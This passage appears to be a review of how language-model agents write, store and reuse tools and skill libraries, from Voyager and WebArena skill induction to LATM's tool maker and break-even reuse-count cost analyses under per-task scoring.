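# Tool making and reusable skill libraries in language-model agents: investment that pays off in later tasks

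## Tools, skill libraries and how language-model agents are scored

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. It may search the web, edit files or call the software behind a calendar or a shop, and many agents can also write new functions. Most of this code is used for one job and then discarded. Some systems save the useful parts, together with written instructions, in a skill library for the agent to use in later jobs. Writing something reusable takes effort immediately, while the benefit comes later, if at all, and often on a task that nobody has set yet. Software teams face the same trade-off when they decide whether to turn a quick script into a shared function. Agent developers also train and test their agents by score, and the usual scores cover one job at a time,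 so they don't count the benefit to later jobs.

AppWorld, a benchmark that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Gmail and Venmo, with 457 functions that an agent can call from Python code on behalf of a simulated user. Its 750 tasks come in groups of three, with similar instructions but different users within each group. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows two versions of one step in such a task, in which the agent has to log in to Spotify with the address jay@gmail.com. One agent already has the user's passwords from an earlier step and writes a few one-off lines that pick out the Spotify entry and pass it to the app's login function. The other writes a function named `spotify_login`, which takes an email address, fetches the user's passwords, finds the right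 one, logs in and returns the result. It then calls the function with the same address and gets the same result as the first agent.

The second version is longer, and the extra text doesn't help with this one login. It helps in the next Spotify task, where a single line can replace both the password lookup and the login. The function works for any user but only for Spotify. A version that took the app's name as a second argument might cover Venmo and Gmail as well, but it would take a little more care to write, and a Venmo task may never come up.

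### How an agent acts

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to language models, which perceive and act through tools. It defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses a tool by generating the function's name and input arguments. Some tools gather information (a clock, a search engine), others change something (a function that posts to a website), and others only compute. A model with only a calculator is therefore arguably not an agent, since it neither observes nor changes its environment.

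Their example of a call is a question about today's weather. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After "It is", it writes the name of a weather function with its parentheses, and the completed call interrupts the writing. The server that hosts the function runs it and returns "sunny", which replaces the call, and the model continues the sentence. An agent repeats this cycle many times in a task. The *harness* is the program that runs the cycle, manages the working files and determines what text the model receives. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent skills, therefore treats an agent as a model inside a harness and tests every model under four harnesses to avoid confusing the model's effect with the harness's.

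The model can also write a whole program, with loops, conditions and several functions, instead of making a single call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems.) With direct calls, the full transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. In code, the transcript can go straight from one function to the other. The agent can also turn code it writes this way into new tools, since `spotify_login` is mostly code that the agent would have written anyway, with a name and an argument added.

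### What has to outlive the task

Anything an agent writes is kept either in its working files or in the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. If the harness discards both at the end of a task, any function the agent wrote is lost. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new.

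The agent can reuse the login function tomorrow only if something copies it to storage that outlasts the task. The agent that Wang, Yan and colleagues built saves the function once it runs without error, which is a weak check because a function can run cleanly and still do the wrong thing. The next session then needs a way to find out that the function exists. In the Agent Skills format, which every major harness now supports according to Dong and colleagues, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, whose header gives a name and a short description. The folder may also hold scripts and reference material. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the names and descriptions into the context window. The model requests the full instructions when a description seems to match the job. It may miss the right skill or load a wrong one, which can be worse than loading none.

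Jiang and colleagues' formal definition of a skill helps to show why a stored function needs such a description. They write a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C tests whether the skill applies given the situation and the goal, π is the policy (the procedure itself), T determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, the parameters and what comes back. In the login example, π is the body of the function, T is the point at which the function returns, and R is the name `spotify_login` with its email argument and returned result. C is not in the code, so the model has to work out from the name and the description when a login is needed.

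Papers define "tool" and "skill" differently. Jiang and colleagues use "tool" for a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making of its own, and "skill" for a procedure that may call several tools. Wang, Cheng and colleagues count any function the model can call as a tool, which is more convenient when agents write their own. Here, a tool is a function or program that an agent can call while it works, and a skill is a stored, reusable way of doing something, whether code or written instructions. For example, `spotify_login` is both a tool and a skill once the harness has saved it.

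### Four places to keep experience

An agent could save what it learned from that Spotify login in several forms, including code or a plain-language note such as "fetch the user's passwords, take the entry for Spotify, log in with the email address". A note is easy to write and leaves room for judgement, but the model has to read and interpret it at each use. According to *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), nobody can verify such a note before deployment, whereas developers can check code offline and reuse it with other models. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) adds that code lowers costs, because an agent need not repeat reasoning it has successfully turned into code.

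There is some experimental support for storing skills as code. On web-browsing tasks, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports an 11.3% gain in success rate for an agent with skills stored as programs over one with skills stored as text. Part of that gain may come from verification rather than format, because the programs had been checked by running them and the texts had not. In a comparison that placed both kinds in the agent's memory, switching to verified programs added 4.2 points. Text also suited memory better, because agents tried to call programs that were there only for reference. Many skills therefore combine text and code. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) rates these hybrids as the hardest to maintain, since the instructions and the code have to stay consistent.

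A harness can also keep the whole record of a past attempt, with every action and result, and show it to the model when a similar task arrives. Synapse, a system for web tasks, does this. Such records hold more detail than any other form of stored experience, but *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as heavily dependent on their original context and poor at generalising. A record of Jay's login, for example, contains Jay's address and other details specific to that day, and the model has to separate the general method from them.

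The last place is the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training on many AppWorld tasks can shift them until the model writes correct login code with no stored help. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used this approach with a fairly small open model of 14 billion parameters and no skill library. In February 2026 their agent topped the public AppWorld leaderboard, completing 86.9% of the tasks in the normal test set. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) likens weights to memory for facts and skills to memory for procedures, but the comparison is loose, since Pu and colleagues' model holds procedures in its weights. The more useful difference is that weights change only with more training, and what one model has learnt cannot be copied to a different model as a file, the way a function can.

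These places also differ in who does the work of filling them. Developers schedule and pay for training runs, and a harness can log past attempts without any work by the agent. Skills have to be written, and if the agent writes them, it does so in the middle of a task, using the same budget of steps and tokens it needs for the task. In Wang, Yan and colleagues' training runs, that budget was at most 40 turns of 1,500 tokens each.

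### Learning from a group of attempts

*Reinforcement learning* changes a model's weights according to how its attempts score. In the loop that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes for ordinary text, the model generates answers, a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights based on the scores. For agents on benchmarks like AppWorld, automatic tests usually replace the second model.

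In one round, as Pu and colleagues describe it, the model receives a task, writes code, gets the Python interpreter's output, and continues until it stops or runs out of turns or context. Hidden tests then check the final state of the apps. The reward may be the fraction of tests passed, or it may be 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Pu and colleagues prefer the all-or-nothing reward because, they argue, partial credit can reinforce an approach that is wrong overall.

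A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a score of 0.5 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same task with one another. The model tries the task G times and attempt i earns the reward rᵢ. In its simplest form, the *advantage* of that attempt is

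Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Wang, Yan and colleagues use groups of eight attempts. If two succeed and earn a reward of 1 each, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Wang, Yan and colleagues omit this step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second model. According to Pu and colleagues, these two methods and their variants dominate the training of agents, GRPO especially.

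If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that task. Pu and colleagues calculate the chance of avoiding this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hard task with p = 0.05, this is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Groups with identical rewards also become common once the model has mastered a task and nearly every attempt succeeds.

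The advantage is also computed for the attempt as a whole, so training reinforces every token the model wrote in a successful attempt equally, whether it belonged to the decisive step or to a pointless detour. A login function in one successful attempt therefore becomes more likely in future, but so does one-off login code in another.

### Scoring one task at a time

A *task* is one problem with its own check for success. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards and credits them to the agent's actions, and the sum is the *return*. An episode can contain several tasks. Wang, Yan and colleagues, for example, train on pairs of tasks, with the skills from the first available in the second. In most agent training, however, each episode is a single task, the only reward arrives at the end, and the return is the score on that task. This is *per-task scoring*. It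 is a case of what researchers call myopic training, in which an action is not credited with rewards that arrive after a set boundary.

Evaluation tends to follow the same rule. In the default runs of Dong and colleagues' benchmark, each attempt begins with a new session, a new working directory and an empty memory, and nothing it produces enters the context of a later run. This isolation keeps repeated trials independent and makes it possible to tell whether an improvement came from the skills under test or from the agent's own notes. The benchmark also includes a separate condition with memory switched on. In the default condition, human experts supply the skills, so the score measures how well an agent uses a library but not how well it might add to one.

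Per-task scoring therefore doesn't distinguish between the two Spotify agents as long as both complete the task. The second version's extra work counts towards the first task and the saving towards a later one, so no single score includes both.

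## Agents that write and keep their own skills

Developers can get an agent to prepare for later tasks without scoring it on them, by telling the model in its prompt to write reusable code and programming the harness to save whatever works. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 through a programming interface to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. The researchers never changed the model's weights, so the agent could keep what it learned only in a library of JavaScript functions.

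### How Voyager fills its library

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so the agent uses GPT-4 to propose its own tasks, a step that Wang, Xie and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, and lists of its completed and failed tasks. The next task should be new but not too hard. In a desert, for example, harvesting sand and cactus is better than looking for iron. The prompt also rules out building and placing things, because the agent couldn't see the screen and its status wouldn't show whether it had succeeded.

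In a second call, GPT-4 writes a function to carry out the task. It receives some basic commands that the researchers wrote, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, along with up to five functions from the library. The game runs the new function and returns messages about problems, such as needing two more planks to make sticks, along with any errors from the code interpreter. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The interpreter found no such item, and GPT-4 changed the function to craft a wooden axe.

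A function must run without errors and complete its task before it enters the library. A third call to GPT-4 acts as a critic, which compares the task with the agent's state afterwards, decides whether the agent succeeded, and suggests a fix if it did not. To judge the task "Mine 5 iron_ore", the critic has to count raw iron in the inventory as mined ore. It sometimes makes mistakes in these judgments. For example, it failed to accept spider string as evidence of a dead spider. If GPT-4 does not satisfy the critic within four rounds, the agent moves on to another task and may retry the failed one later.

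Once the critic approves a function, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it. Another model converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the harness saves the function in the library under that embedding. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to do it. The harness embeds the advice together with the latest feedback from the game, then fetches the five functions whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.

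GPT-4 receives the code of those functions and can call them in the new one. For example, `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog` if the inventory has no logs, and `smeltFiveRawIron` calls `craftFurnace` if the agent has no furnace. A function of a few lines can therefore trigger a long series of actions, and later functions can call it too.

### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang, Xie and colleagues compared it with. It also moved through the game's sequence of tools much faster. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, whereas AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent that they adapted to the game, needed 92, which gives the paper's headline figure of 15.3 times faster. For iron tools the averages were 21 and 135 rounds. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one run out of three.

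Most of that lead came from parts of Voyager other than the library. AutoGPT also lacked the curriculum and the critic, and Voyager without its library still reached wooden tools in 7 rounds, stone in 9 (two fewer than the full system) and iron in 29. The curriculum and critic also mattered more than the library for finding items. Replacing the curriculum with a random one cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. The library mattered later in the runs, when discoveries tended to level off without it. None of the three runs without the library reached diamond tools, but the full system did so in only one of three, which is weak evidence that the library was the reason.

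The test in a new world isolates the library's effect better. Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, started a fresh world and set four unseen tasks, including crafting a diamond pickaxe and a compass. They allowed three attempts at each task and up to 50 rounds per attempt. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without it, the agent still succeeded eleven times, but averaged 26 to 36 rounds. The library mostly reduced the rounds GPT-4 needed for tasks it could already do. It helped AutoGPT more, which failed all twelve attempts on its own and completed four with Voyager's library. These counts exclude the rounds spent building the library.

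Researchers still use Voyager for comparison, although it was built on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. *Better, Faster, Stronger* tests it on Crafter, a simpler survival game with 22 achievements, under stricter rules. The original agent could continue after dying, but the Crafter version has to start again in a new world with an empty inventory, keeping only its skills.

### From Minecraft to websites

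Work on websites is similarly repetitive, since many different errands on a shopping site begin with a product search. Much of the research after Voyager therefore used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map service. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stored skills for these sites as text workflows. Each workflow has a short description of a goal and a series of steps, and each step notes the state of the page, the reasoning and the action.

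The agent in this system works through the benchmark in order rather than proposing its own tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, because the agent has no access to the official result. If the model judges that it did, the harness prompts the model to extract routines smaller than the whole task and to replace specific values with placeholders. An order for dry cat food on Amazon should yield a routine for finding a product on Amazon, with `{product-name}` in place of the cat food. The harness then adds the routine to the agent's memory for later tasks on the same site. Routines can also build on one another. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and later extended that routine to look up the place's zip code.

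With GPT-4, the system completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written knowledge of the sites. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0%. But WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, so a workflow might help only with near-copies of the task it came from. To check this, Wang, Mao and colleagues tested their agent on 197 tasks that each came from a different template. It completed 33.2% of them, while a baseline that read the same page data without workflows completed 20.5%. The agent's lead over this baseline was 12.7 points, down from 20.5 points on the full benchmark. Part of the original gain probably came from the near-copies, although the shorter run also gave the agent fewer tasks to learn from.

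*Agent Skill Induction*, the method in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, stores Python functions that the agent can use as actions alongside clicking and typing. Once a model has judged a task successful, the method tests the new functions before storing them. A model rewrites the original attempt, replacing clicks with calls to the functions meant to cover them. The harness removes any ordinary actions after the last call, because a final step that sends the user the right answer would pass even if the functions did nothing. The agent then solves the task again, starting with the steps that remain. A function enters the library only if the evaluator model accepts the result, the new attempt called the function, and every call to it changed the page.

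Functions passed this strict test on 15.6% of occasions, whereas Agent Workflow Memory, which has no such test, added new skills on 31.4%. Verification also seems worthwhile, since it accounted for part of the advantage of code over text described earlier. The functions shorten the work as well. In one task that the researchers devised to test this, changing both the billing and the shipping address after a house move, the agent with functions needed 4 steps, the one with text workflows needed 27, and the one with no skills used up its limit of 50. Tasks like this favour stored functions because they repeat the same sequence of steps.

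Functions can also stop working when the site changes. The researchers tried the skills their agent had learned on WebArena's shop on the live website of the retailer Target. The product search still worked, but the sorting function was written for a drop-down menu, and Target's site opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually noticed and rarely tried to call the outdated function. When allowed to revise its skills on the new sites, the agent did so and took slightly fewer steps on average.

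In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes its skills before the first user task, while exploring a website for 160 iterations. GPT-4o proposes skills to practise and is instructed to make them new, short and reusable. The agent attempts each one, and a model judges the attempt. GPT-4o then turns a successful attempt into a Python function, and the harness tests the function by running it, with made-up arguments if it needs any. If the function fails, GPT-4o debugs it. On Drugs.com, the agent wrote `identify_pill`, which takes the marking on a pill and, optionally, its colour and shape. The function's documentation logs past uses, including a failure in which several buttons on the page matched "Search" and the correction that followed.

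SkillWeaver raised the success rate on WebArena by 31.8% in relative terms according to the paper's abstract, or 39.8% according to its results section. Zheng and colleagues also gave the same kind of library to an agent running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and its success rate rose by 54.3%. As with AutoGPT in Minecraft, the weaker agent benefited from a library it had not built.

### Do the gains hold up?

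The benefit varies a good deal with the model and the test. The table shows percentage success rates on WebArena from three papers that tested one or both of the methods that write skills after each task.

| Model | Source | No skills | Agent Workflow Memory (text) | Agent Skill Induction (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Wang, Mao and colleagues | 15.0 | 35.5 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* | 32.7 | 36.3 | 40.4 |
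| GPT-4.1 | Li and colleagues | 28.1 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Li and colleagues | 16.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 |

The last two rows come from *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reran both methods with newer models. Text workflows no longer helped, while functions still added 4 to 5 points. The workflows didn't help even Qwen3-4B, a small model that completes few tasks unaided, so the change probably isn't just because newer models need less written advice. Differences in the harness may explain some of it. *SkillAny* also tested these methods as competitors to its own, which reached 37.6% with GPT-4.1. Still, functions have beaten text in both papers that compared the two, with three different models.

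Li and colleagues' method still writes its skills after the task, but it cuts each successful attempt into short overlapping stretches and looks for a reusable routine in each. It also chooses skills again at every step, since the current page may require a routine that wasn't evident from the original instruction. The system in *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026) converts records of past attempts into programs based on explicit logical rules.

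### Writing during the task

Most agents choose each action from a fixed list, which limits what they can do and takes people a lot of work to write. The agent in *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) can instead write a new action as a program in the middle of a task, use it immediately and keep it for later. This helps when no existing action fits or when one fails in an unexpected case. At publication, the system ranked first on the public leaderboard of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

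Whether an agent should write skills during or after a task depends partly on the information available at each point. Afterwards, the agent can use the whole attempt, including which steps were detours, to extract a routine from the parts that worked. During the task, it has to predict which parts of the work will come up again. But a function written midway may be useful in the same task if the step recurs.

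Writing skills after the task also has drawbacks. Wang, Yan and colleagues had their agent, which wrote `spotify_login`, write skills during the task because a separate round of skill writing adds text to a context window that a long task may have nearly filled. They also expected reinforcement learning to work less well if solving tasks and writing skills were separate. The test in Agent Skill Induction is another drawback, because the agent has to do the task twice. *Better, Faster, Stronger* leaves this test out of its comparison, which allows no repeated attempts. Many real tasks, such as placing an order, don't allow them either.

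### Who decides to invest

In Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction and SkillWeaver, the developers decided in advance that the agent should prepare for later tasks, and they built this into the prompts and the harness. The models did not learn to do it through reinforcement learning.

| System | When the model writes skills | What the prompt asks for | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
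| Voyager | In every round of coding | A generic function that later functions can call | Saves each function the critic approves |
| Agent Workflow Memory | After each success | Routines smaller than the task, with placeholders | Adds the routines to the agent's memory |
| Agent Skill Induction | After each success | Functions for the reusable parts of the attempt | Tests the functions and adds those that pass to the list of actions |
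| SkillWeaver | Before any user task | New, short, reusable skills | Runs the functions and has the model fix failures |

These systems show that language models could write reusable code by 2023. GPT-4's functions worked in a new Minecraft world, and they helped a different agent. But the models did not always follow their prompts. Voyager's prompt instructs GPT-4 to make its function generic because it "will be reused for building more complex functions". The examples that Wang, Xie and colleagues print from the library nevertheless include `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, which have the quantities fixed in the code. This is partly because the prompt also requires the main function to take the agent as its only argument, so a number cannot be passed in. The second function also equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one, although the prompt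 warns against this kind of assumption.

The critic's check could not rule out either function, because it tests only whether the agent has completed the current task, and a function for exactly five fish can do that as well as a function for any number. Agent Skill Induction also checks a function on the task it came from. Both systems therefore use a per-task test to decide which skills to keep, and the instruction in the prompt is the main pressure towards generality. SkillWeaver does somewhat better, since it can run a function with arguments that didn't occur in the original attempt.

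Models do not always reuse their skills when told to. Agent Skill Induction uses the rewritten opening because agents often solved the task again without calling their new functions, which left the functions untested. When Wang, Yan and colleagues tried to run their skill library with less capable open models, careful prompts were not enough, and they first had to fine-tune the model on examples from stronger models. They argue that any library built on prompting is limited by the model's ability to follow instructions.

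It is less clear what a model would do if nobody told it to write reusable skills. Voyager's ablations remove the curriculum, the library and each type of feedback in turn, but not the request for reusable functions. A more direct test would keep the library, drop the request and count how often the agent chose to write and save something general using its own budget. The answer matters less for a capable model that follows the instruction, since a developer can always add it to the prompt, but the instruction doesn't specify when a skill is worth writing. The harness of Agent Workflow Memory prompts for routines after every successful task, whether or not a similar task is likely to come up again. This wastes little effort on WebArena, where similar tasks come up constantly.

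The agent built by Wang, Yan and colleagues has to judge whether a new function is worth writing. At each step it can write a function and call it, or use the app's existing functions directly. Its developers therefore had to find a way to teach it when the extra work was worthwhile.

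## How many reuses pay for a tool

Writing a tool is worthwhile if it will save more on later tasks than it cost to make. The *break-even reuse count* is the number of later uses at which the savings catch up with the cost:

N* = M / (a − b)

Here M is the number of tokens, dollars or minutes spent making the tool, a is the number a task takes without it, and b is the number the same task takes with it. A tool that takes 600 tokens to write and saves 200 tokens per use breaks even at three uses. A tool may recover the time spent making it but never the money. If b is no smaller than a, no number of uses will recover M.

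### An expensive model makes the tool, a cheap one uses it

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a system in which GPT-4 writes a Python function for one type of question and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much cheaper model, answers questions of that type by calling the function. One type is a puzzle in which the model must work out the order of five objects, such as books on a shelf, from clues about which is to the right of which.

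GPT-4 reads three solved examples and writes a function meant to solve any question of that type. For the puzzle, the function tries every possible order until one fits all the clues. If the code crashes, GPT-4 reads the error message and tries again, up to three times. It then turns three more solved questions, the validation samples, into calls to the function and checks the answers. At this stage it can correct the calls but not the function. It then packages the function with those calls as examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the package along with each new question and only has to translate the question into a call.

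Let C be the cost of a GPT-4 call and c the cost of a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. At the time, C was over 15 times c. Cai and colleagues give the cost of answering n questions as O(nC) with GPT-4 and O(nc + C) with the tool. This notation drops constant factors, but the break-even point depends on how many GPT-4 calls it takes to make the tool. It takes three calls, one per stage, if there are no mistakes, and about nine if every retry is used. Suppose it takes six and C is exactly 15c. The tool then costs 90c to make and saves 14c per question, so it pays for itself by the seventh question (90/14 ≈ 6.4). Over the 240 test questions of each type, the tool reduces the total cost from 3,600c to 330c.

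GPT-4 made a working tool in only three of five trials for the ordering puzzle, and likewise for a scheduling task. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each working tool for these tasks costs 90c/0.6 = 150c on average, and the break-even count rises to 11.

All of this assumes that the alternative is GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own, the tool never saves money, because that model makes one call per question with or without the tool, and making the tool is an added cost. The gain is in accuracy, shown here as the percentage of correct answers.

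| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Remainder problems | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

A developer can include accuracy in the calculation by putting a price on a correct answer. Over 100 scheduling questions, the tool yields about 81 more correct answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and making it costs 150c. The tool is therefore worth making if a correct answer is worth at least the cost of about two cheap calls, which seems a low price for a correct meeting time.

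### Costs that the simple formula leaves out

The questions within each of these types all need the same single tool, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues point out in their survey, so reuse was certain and finding the tool took no effort. In a mixed stream of n questions, a tool pays for itself if

nq(a − b) > M/p + nd + U

where q is the share of questions that the tool fits, p is the share of makings that succeed, d is the cost of looking for a tool on each question, and U is the cost of upkeep.

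Dividing M by p is accurate only if failures cost the same as successes, and they can cost far more. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a strong model writes skills for robots. The seven skills that worked cost under $10 each, with a median of $6.69, while nine failed attempts in the main experiment cost between $11 and $48 each. With failures included, the cost per finished skill was $55, about eight times the median cost of a success.

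LATM uses a third model, the *dispatcher*, to look up tools. The dispatcher, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads a list of the stored functions with their descriptions, then names the new question's type or marks it as unknown. If the type is unknown, GPT-4 or a person answers the question, and the system stores the question until it has enough similar ones to make a tool. On random mixtures of the six types, the dispatcher picked the right tool 95% of the time. When some types had no tool yet, it correctly decided whether a new one was needed 96% of the time.

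The dispatcher adds one cheap call to every question, whether or not a tool fits. If one question in ten fits the only tool in the library, ten questions bring one saving of 14c and ten look-ups at c each, a net gain of 4c. At that rate it takes 225 questions to recover 90c, and the tool has to serve about 23 of them instead of seven. If fewer than one question in 14 fits, the look-ups cost more than the tool saves. One look-up can cover several tools, but a longer list costs more to read. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, a paper from the company Pheo, Weber and Taneja (2026) found that the cost of a look-up doubled when their library grew from five entries to ten. For web agents, a library can add steps as well as lengthen prompts. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that giving such agents tools generally raised their token use, most of all for an agent with a very large library, which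 took extra steps to search for and inspect tools. SOAR and ACT-R, two rule-based AI systems that predate language models, also lost performance as their learned rules accumulated, and the remedy in both cases was to forget some.

Upkeep includes monitoring the tool, maintaining a fallback and paying for reviewers' time. Weber and Taneja also count only the uses that occur before the work changes and the tool no longer fits. They expect a negative net return for a skill that belongs to one customer and runs a few hundred times a year, though they haven't tested this. Tailoring a tool closely to one customer lowers the return further because fewer users share its cost.

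### The sum with current models

Weber and Taneja had four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, translate English questions into database queries, at 0.18 to 0.43 cents per question. An agent wrote a fixed query template for each recurring type of question, for about a cent or less per template. When a simple text pattern chose the template for free, the templates broke even after 1.3 to 6.7 uses, depending on the model they replaced. But the patterns recognised only the wording they came from and missed all 40 paraphrased questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, chose the template instead, it recognised 39 of the 40. It cost about a tenth of a cent per question, which raised the break-even point to between 5.4 and 24.1 uses, roughly four times as many.

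Much of that increase comes from the narrower price gap. In LATM the expensive call cost 15 times as much as the cheap one, but here it cost only about two to four times as much. The break-even count in the LATM calculation rises from 7 to 8 with C = 4c, and to 12 with C = 2c.

The break-even count in tokens also depended on how much the replaced model reasoned. Making a template took 7,691 tokens, and answering a question with it took 888. Without the template, Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned at length and used 1,998 tokens per question, so the template broke even after seven uses. Sonnet, the most accurate of the four models, rarely reasoned at length and used 1,032 tokens, so the stored plan saved it little and the break-even count rose to 53.

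Mistakes also reduce the benefit of reuse. Haiku accepted 39 paraphrases and got one wrong. It chose the right template but filled in the wrong category name, so the database returned 0 instead of 19. No model reasoned about the question afterwards, so the system was unlikely to catch the error.

Results are more mixed on larger agent tasks. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), three agents running GPT-5.5 wrote skills from their successful attempts and then repeated the same tasks with them. Writing a skill took a median of 364,000 to 557,000 tokens. For the coding agent Claude Code, median use per task fell from 503,000 tokens to 352,000, so four uses of a skill save more tokens than writing it used. For Codex, another of the agents, median use rose from 325,000 to 922,000, so its skills never saved tokens, although they cut its running time by more than half. Testing skills on the tasks they came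 from also overstates their benefit, and the figures leave out tasks for which the agents produced no usable skill, 28 of 75 for Codex.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also repeated the same tasks and still found no saving in tokens or dollars on a subset of 12, where GPT-5.4 mini wrote the skills. In *SkillGen* (2026), building a skill took 5.6 million tokens on average, about $8.20 at GPT-5.4 Mini prices, and the average call then grew from 3,589 tokens to 4,537. Such a skill is worth its cost only if it improves accuracy, as the LATM tool does against GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), by contrast, leaving aside the cost of making the skills, all four generation methods produced skills that reduced the tokens needed to solve tasks. Over 97% of those tokens were input. An agent rereads its context at every step, so a skill that removes a few steps can probably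 save more tokens than its own text adds.

| Source | What the agent made | Break-even reuse count |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Python functions | 7 to 11 in dollars, assuming six calls per making |
| Weber and Taneja | Query templates | 5.4 to 24.1 in dollars with a model as dispatcher; 7 to 53 in tokens |
| *MUSE-Autoskill* | Skills from successful attempts | 4 or 5 in tokens for two agents, never for Codex |
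| Peng and colleagues | Skills for repeated tasks | Never in tokens or dollars; 9 or 14 in running time |

Even a tool that costs little to make may not pay for itself, because a capable agent can often do without it at little extra cost. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a command line for 654 office tasks. In one condition, the agents could also store their own tools for later tasks. They reused between 44% and 100% of these tools, depending on the model and benchmark, but the tools brought no detectable gain in score. The average cost per task rose in three of the four comparisons, for example from $0.56 to $0.61, and fell by two cents in the fourth. An agent with a command line can write a short script in a single call, so calling a stored one saves only a few lines. Newly written code also ran without error about as often as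 the stored tools, or more often.

### What the episode boundary does to the sum

At LATM's costs, a tool breaks even at seven uses. A planner with five questions should not build one, because making the tool and using it five times costs 95c, while sending the questions to GPT-4 costs 75c. Now suppose a thousand questions are coming, but each planner is scored only on its own five. Each planner finds no tool and decides not to build one. After 200 rounds they have spent 15,000c, while making the tool at the start would have reduced the total to 1,090c.

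Each planner chose correctly for the five questions that counted towards its score, so better reasoning about those questions would not help, but counting ten questions would. The first planner would then compare 100c with building to 150c without, and build. The other 99 planners would also have the tool if the library persisted between them. Under per-task scoring, only one question counts, and the total is 91c with building and 15c without. Building is then worthwhile only if the agent needs the tool several times within the same task. Discounting later tasks, so that each counts a little less than the one before, makes the cutoff gradual but also lowers the value of building.

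Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. The Minecraft agent in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) uses about 107,000 tokens per task, against 30,000 for Voyager, because it puts a lot of work into improving its skills early in a run. It looks wasteful if judged on its first few tasks, but a finished skill runs without any language-model calls, and the agent used one, `ensureCraftingTable`, 11 times in a single run. It made a diamond tool in every run, at an average cost of about $1.76, while Voyager seldom made one.

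### When nobody knows how often a task will return

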